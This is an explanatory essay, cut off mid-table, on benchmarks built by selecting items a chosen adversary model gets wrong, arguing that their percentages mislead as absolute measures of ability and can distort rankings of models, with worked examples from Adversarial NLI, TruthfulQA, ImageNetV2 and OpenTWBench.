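# Relative and absolute scores on benchmarks built against a model

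## How a test is built against a model, and two ways to read its score

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking a model's answers. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Researchers use them to rank models, and people outside the field use them to get some idea of what the models can do.

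For a long time, most builders chose items without considering how any particular model would do on them. They collected exam questions, or paid people to write questions to a short set of guidelines, and kept what passed a quality check. Many builders now also run an existing model, called the adversary model, on the material and keep the items it gets wrong. The candidate pool is everything the builder had before any selection, and the filtered set is what remains afterwards.

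Suppose a builder has a pool of 1,000 reading questions and the adversary model answers 900 of them correctly, a score of 90%. The builder discards those 900 and publishes the other 100. If the adversary answers as it did before, it scores zero on the filtered set.

### Why builders select against a model

The main reason is saturation, which happens when the leading models all score so close to a benchmark's maximum that the scores no longer separate them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe how quickly language benchmarks saturated. Models approached or passed human scores on all nine language tasks in GLUE. In 2019 the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, invited researchers to submit new tasks, but had to leave most of the submissions off the leaderboard because BERT, a language model from 2018, already did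 as well on them as a majority vote of paid human annotators. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did badly, and by 2021 models had effectively saturated those too.

Earlier benchmarks lasted longer. According to *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass humans on ImageNet, a set of photographs.

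One problem with a saturated test is that it needs many more items to detect the same proportional drop in errors. A rise from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl note that a few thousand items are typically enough to detect the first rise, but detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. Removing the items that current models already get right is an easy way to lower scores to a range where a test of ordinary size can distinguish two models.

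Builders also suspected that the high scores were partly fake. Items that people write quickly for pay tend to contain accidental clues, and a model can learn those clues instead of the skill. Selecting against a model removes the items it gets right this way. Bowman and Dahl argue against the whole practice, but they grant that it has this benefit and that it lets builders adjust an old process for writing items so that it keeps producing hard ones, at least for a while.

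### Three constructions

**Filtering an existing pool.** The thousand-question example is the simplest form of adversarial filtering. A single run of a single model is an unreliable guide to which items are easy, so some builders use a more elaborate procedure. The best documented is AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020 with a commonsense dataset called WinoGrande. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts AFLite to filter only test items, as follows.

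1. Train the adversary model briefly on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers that represents the item.
2. Split the training items at random, many times over. On each split, train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from those numbers, and have it predict the answers to the test items as well.
3. For each test item, compute a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
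4. Remove every test item whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Apply a similar rule to the training items, with a cap on how many may go in one round.
5. Repeat with what is left, until a round removes few training items or the training pool has shrunk to a target size.

For example, with ten classifiers and a threshold of 0.75, an item is removed if nine classifiers get it right and kept if only four do. The procedure therefore removes items the adversary reliably gets right, but leaves a few that it sometimes gets right. Phang and colleagues found that in most cases the first round removed more than half the test items, and that stronger adversaries tended to remove more in that round.

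In adversarial writing, people write items while a model answers them, so nobody needs a finished pool of items at the start. Adversarial NLI is the standard example. Its task is natural language inference, which means reading a short passage and deciding whether a further sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues gave each paid writer a passage and one of those three labels, and asked for a sentence that fitted the label but would fool the model. The model answered at once, and the writer saw the probability it had put on each label. The writer stopped if the model was wrong and otherwise tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds.

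One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play and left as the crowd chanted its name. The writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither". The writer guessed that the word "believed" had caused the error.

Other people then checked each sentence where the model's label differed from the writer's. If two checkers agreed with the writer, the item was kept, and if they disagreed with each other, a third broke the tie. In the second round, the model's label differed from the writer's on about 17% of sentences, but the checkers confirmed model errors on only about 8% of all sentences. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so more than 90% of the sentences written in that round were ineligible. Sentences that the model got right went into the training data instead.

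A program, often itself a language model, can take the writer's place and generate items until the model being tested fails. For example, a developer might want to know whether an office assistant ever double-books a room. The program writes a request with two meetings in it, which the assistant handles correctly. Using the assistant's reply, the program writes a harder request, with a third meeting and a late cancellation, then another with a change of time zone. On the sixth attempt the assistant double-books the room, and the program saves that request as an item and starts on the next. Here, checking the calendar is enough to tell whether the assistant failed. When there is no such check, a second model often does the marking, so its mistakes affect the test as well as the assistant's.

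Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" to cover adversarial writing too, whereas Phang and colleagues keep the terms separate. Separating them is useful because the methods leave different records. After filtering, the candidate pool still exists as a file, and anyone who has it can count what the builder removed. After adversarial writing, the failed attempts survive only if someone saved them. A program that adjusts each attempt to the model's last reply has no candidate pool in the ordinary sense, only an open-ended range of possible outputs that nobody can list.

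### From SWAG to current tests

Selection against a model goes back at least to 2016, when Paperno and colleagues published a dataset that Bowman and Dahl count as an early instance. It became a recognisable method with SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense that Zellers and colleagues released in 2018. A year later they released HellaSwag, which used better adversary models. Both tests combined filtering with generation, because a language model wrote the wrong options.

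Adversarial NLI brought in human writers and changed the model they wrote against as the test grew. After each of its three rounds, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the data collected so far and had people write against that one. The adversary was BERT in the first round. From the second round on, it was a group of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor, and the system picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not just learn the quirks of a single model. Nie and colleagues hoped the test would never go stale, because the process could always be repeated. AdversarialQA used a similar method in 2020 for questions about a passage, and in 2021 Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a standing public platform, Dynabench. Its documentation justified abandoning ordinary test sets on the grounds that benchmarks saturate, that they contain artifacts, that researchers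 overfit to them, and that they "can be deceiving".

The practice has since spread from language research to widely known tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from 2025, includes only questions that leading models had failed. Some builders now apply the same kind of selection to tests of whether a model could help someone cause severe harm.

### Two readings of a percentage

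Educational testers ran into bunched scores decades earlier and dealt with them differently. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, recounts the history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing their scores with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which wanted the best people for a limited number of places. By the late 1950s Glaser had taken up programmed instruction, whose practitioners repeatedly revised their teaching materials until practically every student learned the subject. Scores then crowded together at the top, and comparing students with one another became pointless.

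A benchmark builder in that position looks for harder items. In a 1963 article, Glaser proposed instead to change what the score referred to, so that it would show what a student could or could not do, whatever anyone else had scored. Scores of this kind came to be called criterion-referenced, and scores that compare a person with other test-takers came to be called norm-referenced. Popham also uses the plainer words "absolute" and "relative" for the same distinction.

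The absolute reading needs a well-defined population of tasks to refer to. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), a critical history of the idea, quotes a definition by Harris and Stewart in which the test must be a sample of tasks from such a population, so that the score estimates the proportion of those tasks at which the student can succeed. If a test-taker can do a share *p* of the population, and the test is *n* items drawn from it at random, the observed score estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

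Suppose a model scores 60% on 500 items about repairing faulty software. If the items are a random sample from a stated population of faults, the standard error is about two percentage points, and a reader may conclude that the model can repair 60% of such faults, give or take about four points. A manager could use that estimate to plan. On the relative reading, the score means only that the model did better than one that scored 52% on the same items and worse than one that scored 71%. The manager can use it to choose between the models, but not to estimate how many repairs will fail.

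Schools conventionally word relative and absolute scores differently. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* contrasts a student who did better than 85% of a comparison group with a student who mastered 85% of the content. In Popham's ASCD article, a pupil who spells 90% of the words correctly might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other pupils did. AI leaderboards seldom print percentiles. They print the percentage correct and sort by it, so readers get the same figure for both readings, with no warning that the two differ.

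Popham insists that neither label describes a test itself. Each describes an inference drawn from a score, and the same items may support a relative inference but not an absolute one. Glass illustrates how easily the choice of items can spoil an absolute inference. Two items on a standard reading test measured the same tiny skill, recognising the letters "ir" in a printed word. Among second-grade pupils, 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". A test made of items like "firm" would make the same children look like much worse readers than a test made of items like "girl", even if no adversary chose the items.

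Glass mainly criticised the pass mark. He traced how the meaning of "criterion" shifted from a described range of behaviour to a cut-off score, and he argued that every method of setting such cut-offs was arbitrary. An absolute score can be used without a pass mark. But a developer who promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability needs both, and a pass mark cannot correct an unsound absolute score.

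Hard items do not by themselves rule out an absolute reading. Popham's spelling test sampled 250 difficult words, and a score of 90% on it still has a clear meaning because the teachers fixed the list before any pupil sat the test. In a filtered set, a model's mistakes determine which items are included. Bowman and Dahl note in a footnote that, in the limiting case, anyone could test any imperfect model on a benchmark made up entirely of that model's own errors. This raises the question of which reading a filtered set can support, and whether the answer changes when the items concern biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a low percentage may persuade a developer that stronger safeguards can wait.

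## Why the percentage does not measure ability

The language researcher Samuel Bowman has argued most directly against reading these scores as absolute. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he complains that many of his colleagues, tired of hype, now describe models as weaker than they are, and he uses test sets built against a model as one of his main examples.

1. Every model gets something wrong, so a builder can always make a test on which a given model scores zero.
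2. A sufficiently similar model makes many of the same mistakes, so it will also score very low, however able it is.
3. The same can be done to a person. Annotators on language tasks often disagree because the question is a matter of judgement, and the answer key records what the majority thought. A careful and well-qualified person will sometimes side with the minority, and the key will count that as an error. With enough such items, a builder has a test on which that person scores zero.
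4. Nobody would infer from that zero that the person cannot read. A model's zero, obtained in the same way, is no better as evidence that the model cannot.

Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". In the talk slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues that if a technique can assign some humans 0% competence at a language task, its absolute scores are not informative.

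The human case is the main argument. It shows that someone with any level of ability short of perfection could score zero on a filtered set, so the percentage can't be read as a measure of absolute ability. The score may still carry some information, and the paper treats comparisons between models as a largely separate issue.

The results of Adversarial NLI fit the argument. The BERT model that the first-round writers had tried to fool scored 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary test of natural language inference, but 0% on the first round. It scored about 29% on each of the later rounds, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa instead. Every other model in the main results did worse on round two than on round one. The BERT model did better because the round-two writers were no longer targeting it. Selection explains its 0%, but may not explain the whole fall from 91% to 29%, because the passages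 in Adversarial NLI are longer than those in SNLI.

Researchers have nevertheless treated such scores as measures of ability. Among papers that cite Adversarial NLI, Bowman found that Talmor and colleagues (2020) had used its results to claim that language models ignore negation, and that Hidey and colleagues (2020) had used them to claim that numerical reasoning and lexical inference are difficult. But a sentence containing a negation or a number entered the test only if the model failed on it, so the test cannot show how often the model handles either correctly.

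Bender and colleagues (2021) cited scores on filtered data to argue that systems built on language models do not understand language at all. Liu and colleagues (2020) used the adversary models' own scores to say that BERT-style models may still fail catastrophically in adversarial scenarios, a claim Bowman calls trivial but easy to misread. His four cases show that papers make this mistake, but he does not count how many do.

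### A worked example

Suppose a model, A, is tested on a pool of 1,000 items. Across repeated runs, it always gets 600 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and always fails the remaining 200. It averages 700 correct answers per run, so its accuracy is 70%.

Suppose model A always fails 200 of the candidate items and gets another 200 right half the time. A builder runs A once and keeps the items it fails, which are the first 200 and about 100 of the second. A's recorded score on these roughly 300 items is 0%, because the builder kept only failures. If the builder runs A on them again, A will get about 50 right, or 17%.

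Other builders could start with the same model and pool but filter the items differently. A stricter builder keeps only the items that A fails on two separate runs. About 50 of the 200 items that A gets right half the time remain, which leaves 250 items, and A scores about 25 out of 250, or 10%, on a new run. A more lenient builder runs A many times and removes only the items it gets right on at least three-quarters of the runs. All 200 items that A gets right half the time stay, and A scores about 100 out of 400, or 25%.

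The rise from 0% to 17% is an example of regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually due partly to chance, and the chance part does not repeat. A had failed 100 of the kept items partly by bad luck, and it got about half of them right on the next run. It fails the other 200 every time. Rerunning therefore brings A's score back to its true average on the kept items, which is 17%, rather than to 70%.

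The same reasoning gives a general formula. An item that a model gets right with probability *p* survives one run of the filter with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score on a fresh run is therefore the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pool, divided by the average of 1 − *p*. If *p* has mean μ and variance σ² across the pool, this comes to:

μ − σ²/(1 − μ)

For model A, μ is 0.7 and σ² is 0.16, which gives a fresh score of 17%. A model with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly has zero variance, so its fresh score is still 70%. A model that always gets the same 700 items right has a variance of 0.21 and scores zero again. All three models have 70% accuracy on the pool, but their fresh scores on their own filtered sets range from 0% to 70%, depending only on how consistent their mistakes are.

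The size of the pool does not affect the scores either. Suppose the builder had started with 9,000 more items, all easy enough that A always gets them right. A's accuracy on the pool would be 97%, but the filter would remove all the added items, leaving the same 300 items and the same scores of 0% and 17%. Someone who has only the filtered set cannot tell whether A can do 70% or 97% of the task.

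*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) states that a result on any test depends both on how well models do at each level of difficulty and on how the questions are spread across those levels. Selecting questions against a model changes that spread without changing the model.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured a rebound similar to the one in the example. BERT scored zero on the AdversarialQA questions that people had written against it. The researchers then retrained BERT ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. On average, the retrained copies gave exactly the expected answer to 19.7% of the questions. They had no extra training data to make them more capable than the original, and scored higher only because some of their mistakes were different. The chance variation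 here comes from training, so rerunning a model that always gives the same answer to the same question would not reveal it.

### Gentler filters and wider pools

Bowman's first step holds only if the adversary fails every item, which not all filters require. AFLite, for example, uses simple classifiers rather than a fully trained model's final answers. Bowman concedes in a footnote that this avoids the most direct form of the problem, but adds that AFLite can still distort absolute scores by any amount, in a way unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

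Phang and colleagues measured the distortion on MNLI, another test of natural language inference. Most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After they filtered the test with their strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, on a task with three possible answers. The order of the models also became unstable. So although AFLite does not guarantee a score of zero, the percentage still should not be read as an absolute measure of ability.

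The items that survive the filter are probably harder in general, not only for the adversary. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) found that people also did somewhat worse on a filtered version of SNLI, though the filter hurt them much less than it hurt any model. But how much harder the items are depends on the adversary and threshold the builder chose, and a reader cannot remove the effect of that choice from the final percentage.

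Using several adversaries addresses a different worry, that one model's failures may be unrepresentative of other models'. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal multiple-choice test that was meant to be impossible to answer from the options alone. The builders filtered it until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, got only 20.4% of the items right. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, got 51.5% of the same items right with the question hidden, so the low score was specific to Haiku.

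In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the groups of RoBERTa models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the items written against them, where guessing would give 33%. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses shared by that class of model. The inference is reasonable, though the models in each group differed mainly in their random seeds.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected items about Taiwan that were hard for a pool of seven open-weight models, then ran a leave-one-out check, in which a model is tested on items selected without it. The ranking held, and the bias for mid-ranked models stayed within 3%.

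That is good evidence that the selection did not single out one model, but it does not make the percentage a measure of how much a model knows about Taiwan. The builders openly treat the level of the scores as adjustable. They report that deleting only the items every model got right lowered the top scores by 0.6% to 3.0%, and that lowering scores requires writing harder items or selecting harder subsets. If a builder can choose how low the scores will be, a low score partly reflects that choice.

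### Whether a low score at least proves a weakness

A low score still proves that the model has weaknesses, provided the answer key is right. But every current model has weaknesses, and anyone could have said so before the test existed. A builder who deliberately collected the model's failures therefore learns very little when it scores zero on them.

The builder may have learned a lot about the model from searching for its errors. Between the first and second rounds of Adversarial NLI, the writers' median number of attempts per passage rose from two to four, and the average time spent per confirmed error rose from 199 seconds to 355. Nie and colleagues propose using such figures to judge the quality of a model, and the figures do bear on ability if the writers and passages stay comparable. The test score doesn't include this information, because the model scores zero however many attempts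 the writers needed to find each error.

A weakness is also specific to the models tested at the time. In 2017 Jia and Liang published a simple algorithm that altered reading-comprehension items to fool models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original items and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two sets. Bowman found later papers still citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

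He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it. He asks for this only for failures, because developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate the failures.

### TruthfulQA with and without the filter

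Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote both a filtered and an unfiltered set of questions for *TruthfulQA*, so comparing the two sets shows roughly how filtering affects real scores. The benchmark tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They wrote questions that some people answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and dropped those it consistently answered correctly over several random samples. This left 437 questions. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

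Lin and colleagues report average truth scores for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered ones, so the score on the filtered ones can be calculated. The table gives both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Filtered (calculated) | Unfiltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt (the adversary) | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 22 | 26 | 4 |
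| GPT-3 350M | 29 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-J 6B | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 40 | 38 | −2 |

The adversary's score on the filtered questions was half its score on the others. It scored above zero because a question could stay in the set even if the model sometimes got it right, as with the lenient builder in the worked example. UnifiedQA, which has a different architecture and different training data, did slightly better on the filtered questions.

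With this many questions, chance alone gives each gap a standard error of up to about three points. Only the adversary's 14-point gap and the smallest GPT-3's nine-point gap are clearly larger than that. The GPT-3 gap suggests that the unfiltered questions may be somewhat easier for some models regardless of the filter, in which case the filter did not cause all of the adversary's gap.

The second row of the table is the most surprising, because the gap almost disappears when the same 175-billion-parameter model is given a different prompt. Lin and colleagues count "no comment" as a truthful answer, and the helpful prompt drew many more such uninformative replies. The adversary was a model together with a prompt, and changing the prompt removed most of the filter's effect.

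The 28% also does not measure how often GPT-3 answered ordinary questions truthfully. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after seeing what fooled the model, and they expected some models to fail on them. When they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into simple trivia or common sense, the largest GPT-3 model scored high. They warn that TruthfulQA may overestimate or underestimate how truthful a deployed system is.

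*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tried to build a fresh test set to match TruthfulQA, but could not repeat the selection because the GPT-3 version used as the filter was no longer available. The replica therefore had to leave out the filtered questions. The paper found that two later GPT-3 models also did significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

### ImageNetV2 and chance in the selection

Which items happen to be selected can shift absolute scores even when nobody is trying to defeat a model. ImageNet is the clearest case. Its builders kept a photograph only if a convincing majority of paid annotators agreed that it showed the named object.

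In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a replica of ImageNet, called ImageNetV2, from new photographs on Flickr. They tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones by matching their selection frequencies, meaning the share of annotators who accepted each photograph as correctly labelled. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the replica.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to the matching. Recht and colleagues had used only about ten annotators per photograph, so each measured frequency depended partly on chance. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins then have the same results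 as the rigged ones, but if you flip them again, about half the flips will be tails.

The Flickr pool probably contained many more unclear photographs than ImageNet did. A Flickr photograph that eight out of ten annotators accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be an unclear one that happened to get generous annotators. Using a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies and the rest still resembles the raw pool, where *n* is the number of annotators and α and β describe the pool. With ten annotators and the illustrative values α = β = 2, 4/14 of the matched set, or 29%, still resembles the pool.

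They then showed both sets to 40 new annotators per photograph. ImageNetV2's average selection frequency had been slightly higher in the original measurements, at 73% against 71%, but it was lower in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. When they reran the matching on the original data with five annotators instead of ten, the gap in model accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected from their explanation.

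Finally, they estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had truly matched. Reweighting the photographs by the new measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also accounted for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On that estimate, the faulty matching had produced about eight of the original 11.7 points. This estimate depends on assumptions about how selection frequencies are distributed, and it does not account for some annotators being stricter than others. Engstrom and colleagues expect that correcting for this would explain more of the gap.

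Luck made the Flickr photographs in ImageNetV2 look clearer than they were, so models scored lower than people expected from the matching. In adversarial filtering, luck makes some items look harder for the adversary than they are, so its score rises on a second run. Both errors affect the level of the scores. Models' scores on ImageNetV2 still rose linearly with their scores on the original ImageNet, before and after the correction.

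## When the ranking of models can be trusted

Selecting items against a model is more likely to distort a ranking than the faulty matching in ImageNetV2 was, because it lowers some models' scores far more than others'. How far a model's score falls depends on how many of its mistakes it shares with the model used to select the items.

### Scores on another model's failures

Suppose a builder keeps the items that model A gets wrong and then tests model B on them. B's expected score is the share of A's failures that B gets right:

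[P(B right) − P(both right)] / [1 − P(A right)]

All three probabilities refer to the whole candidate pool. The numerator is the share of the pool that B gets right and A gets wrong, and the denominator is the share that A gets wrong.

In the thousand-item example, model A has an accuracy of 70%. The table gives the expected scores of four other models on the items A failed.

| Model B | Accuracy on the pool | Both right | Score on A's failures |
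|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of A | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| Equally able, errors unrelated to A's | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| Weaker, errors unrelated to A's | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Random guesser, four options | 25% | 17.5% | 25% |

The near-copy has the same chance as A of getting each item right, but its luck is independent of A's, so it scores what A would score on a second run. "Unrelated" means that A's failure on an item doesn't make B more likely to fail it.

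The first two models are equally able, yet one scores four times as high as the other. The model with 50% accuracy beats A by 33 points, and even the guesser beats A. Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI, where the RoBERTa adversaries scored worse than guessing on the items written against them.

A ranking that includes the adversary is suspect, but a ranking of other models can also be wrong. Suppose B has an accuracy of 80% and C has 75%. B is somewhat like A, and both are right on 62% of the pool, compared with the 56% expected if their errors were unrelated. C's errors are unrelated to A's. B then scores (0.80 − 0.62)/0.30, or 60%, while C scores 75%. The worse model leads by 15 points, even though the builder never looked at an answer from B or C.

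Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer:

P(B right) − *c*/[1 − P(A right)]

Here *c* is P(both right) − P(A right) × P(B right), the covariance of the two models' results. B's score is its accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the overlap between its mistakes and A's. If B is a fresh run of A, *c* equals σ², which gives the earlier formula for A's score on its own failures. Two models keep their order if their penalties differ by less than their accuracies do. Checking this requires every model's answers on the whole pool, but a reader of the published test has only the filtered set.

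### A condition that protects the order

The filter can't reverse the expected order of two models if the better model is at least as likely as the worse one to get each item right, and the builder chose which items to keep without using either model's answers. Under these conditions, the better model's expected score is at least as high on any subset the builder keeps.

A model's expected score on a subset of items is its average chance of answering those items correctly. If one model's chance is at least as high as another's on every item, its expected score is at least as high too, whichever items the builder picked.

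The proviso matters because A fails some items by chance. Suppose model D matches A on 800 of the thousand items but is slightly worse on the other 200, which A gets right 50% of the time and D 40%. Of the roughly 300 items that A fails in one run, D gets about 40 right, or 13%, while A's recorded score is zero, so the worse model ranks higher. On a fresh run of the same items, A scores 17% and leads again.

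Item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, gives each test-taker a number for ability and each item a curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer. In its simplest forms, each test-taker has a single ability and every curve rises with it, so a more able test-taker has a better chance on every item. If AI models fit this description, filtering the items in any way would not change the models' expected order, although chance could still swap two models of similar ability.

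Items fit the pattern only roughly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should publish results item by item, partly so that others can look for items that break it. One warning sign is an item on which success has a weak or negative relation to success on the rest of the test. *Position* lists formatting quirks, odd answer keys and leaked items among the possible causes.

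Filtering raises the share of items that better models tend to fail. A strong adversary will probably fail such an item too, so the builder keeps it. The adversary gets most of the other items right, and the builder removes those. The condition can therefore hold well enough across the candidate pool but much less well across the items that remain.

### Eighteen adversaries on four tests

Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on how filtering affects rankings. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary for AFLite to filter four existing test sets: MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Then they scored all 18 models on every filtered version and compared the rankings.

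The models ranged from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Phang and colleagues used separate training runs for the models they scored and the partly trained versions that did the filtering. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain their findings.

On all four tests, the order of the models depended on which adversary the researchers used. The stronger adversaries distorted it badly on MNLI and SNLI, but on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that had done well before filtering still tended to do well afterwards.

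Models did particularly badly when the adversary used to filter the benchmark had started from the same pretrained model as they had. For each scored model, this was the case in one of the 18 filtered versions. No model rose in the ranking on that version, and nearly all fell several places. The main exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

The filter never used the scored models' own answers, so the builder met their part of the condition. But two models with the same base share many mistakes even after separate training, as with the near-copy in the table. A model that is better overall can therefore score below its rivals on items that a model with the same base failed.

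Phang and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation for the unstable ranking. A stronger adversary leaves a larger share of very hard items, on which all models do little better than guess, so their order becomes more random. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% after filtering with the strongest adversaries. If 18 models were spread evenly over those ten points, neighboring models would be only 0.6 points apart, while a score of 40% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the ranking would be due to chance even if the filter were fair.

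The models' unfiltered scores support this interpretation. The seven best models on MNLI were within 1.7 points of one another before filtering, so small changes in score could reorder them. The same seven spanned 13 points on Cosmos QA, where filtering changed their order less.

Noise does not explain the effect of a shared base, though. If filtering had merely shuffled the models, some of the weaker ones would have moved up when the filter used their own base, and none did. There are therefore two separate problems: hard filters leave too little difference between models to rank them reliably, and the ranking is biased against models that share the adversary's base. Adding items would partly fix the first problem but not the second.

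The weakest models scored slightly better on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA when the adversary was stronger, even though a stronger adversary made the tests harder for other models. Phang and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. Filtering with a weak adversary would then keep items that defeat those shortcuts, while a strong adversary would get such items right and the filter would remove them.

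They say the results do not rule out building tests this way, but they advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score. They also found that the filter tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers.

### The order changes between rounds of Adversarial NLI

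Adversarial NLI is a natural experiment because the adversary changed between rounds while the task stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the main results of Nie and colleagues. "Ordinary data" means SNLI and MNLI only. "All data" adds a fact-checking dataset and the Adversarial NLI training sets.

| Model and training | SNLI | MNLI (matched) | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
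|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 91.3 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 92.6 | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, all data | 90.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all data | 91.8 | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

With ordinary training data, RoBERTa beats BERT on both standard tests and by 48 points on round 1, but loses to it by 3.5 points on round 2 and 6.7 points on round 3. Each round has about a thousand items, so the 3.5-point gap could be chance, but the 6.7-point gap is nearly four standard errors.

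The RoBERTa in that row is closely related to the models that the writers faced, but it was trained on less data. It still did badly on the examples those models got wrong, just as the models that shared a base with the adversary did in the AFLite experiment.

The models trained on all the data show the same effect more subtly. XLNet is a different kind of model, and no writer wrote examples to fool it. On the standard tests and on round 1, RoBERTa scores highest, followed by XLNet and then BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, XLNet comes first and RoBERTa is less than a point ahead of BERT. XLNet also beats RoBERTa on the three rounds combined, 55.1 to 53.7, so someone who looked only at the combined score would pick XLNet.

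RoBERTa went from six points ahead of XLNet in round 1 to two points behind in round 2. The most obvious reason is the change of adversary, since Nie and colleagues took the passages for both rounds from the same source. However, XLNet might simply be better at the skills that the later rounds test.

Phang and colleagues repeated the exercise with their larger group of models, trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On round 1, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most models except the largest DeBERTa models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance. Results on AdversarialQA were broadly similar, and all models scored lower when the writers had faced a stronger adversary. On these human-written sets, the stronger models still did relatively better overall.

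That is more encouraging for rankings than the AFLite results, but it comes from little data. The 18 models included only two of the writers' adversaries, and neither was among the strongest models, which had distorted the AFLite rankings most when used as adversaries. Phang and colleagues decline to draw a strong conclusion about adversarial writing from this data.

### OpenTWBench and the cost of being in the pool

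The best evidence that a ranking can survive the removal of easy questions comes from *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, which includes a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, drafted four-option questions from a community-written corpus, and another model checked each answer against the source text, which left 2,665 questions. *OpenTWBench* ran seven open-weight models on all of them and published the 1,696 that at least one of the seven got wrong.

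This rule is much gentler than AFLite's. The builders removed 969 items that all seven models had answered correctly. Each model therefore lost the same number of correct answers, so the models must rank in the same order on the published set as on the full set. The gaps between their scores grew because the same differences in correct answers were divided by fewer items. In the builders' results, the best model led the worst by 17.7 points before the selection and by 27.7 points after it.

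The builders' leave-one-out check shows how each model scores when it takes no part in the selection. The table compares these scores with those on the published set, which the builders selected using all seven models. The last column gives the difference, which estimates how many points each model lost by being in the pool.

| Model | All 2,665 items | Selected without it | Published set | Cost of being in the pool (calculated) |
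|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 |

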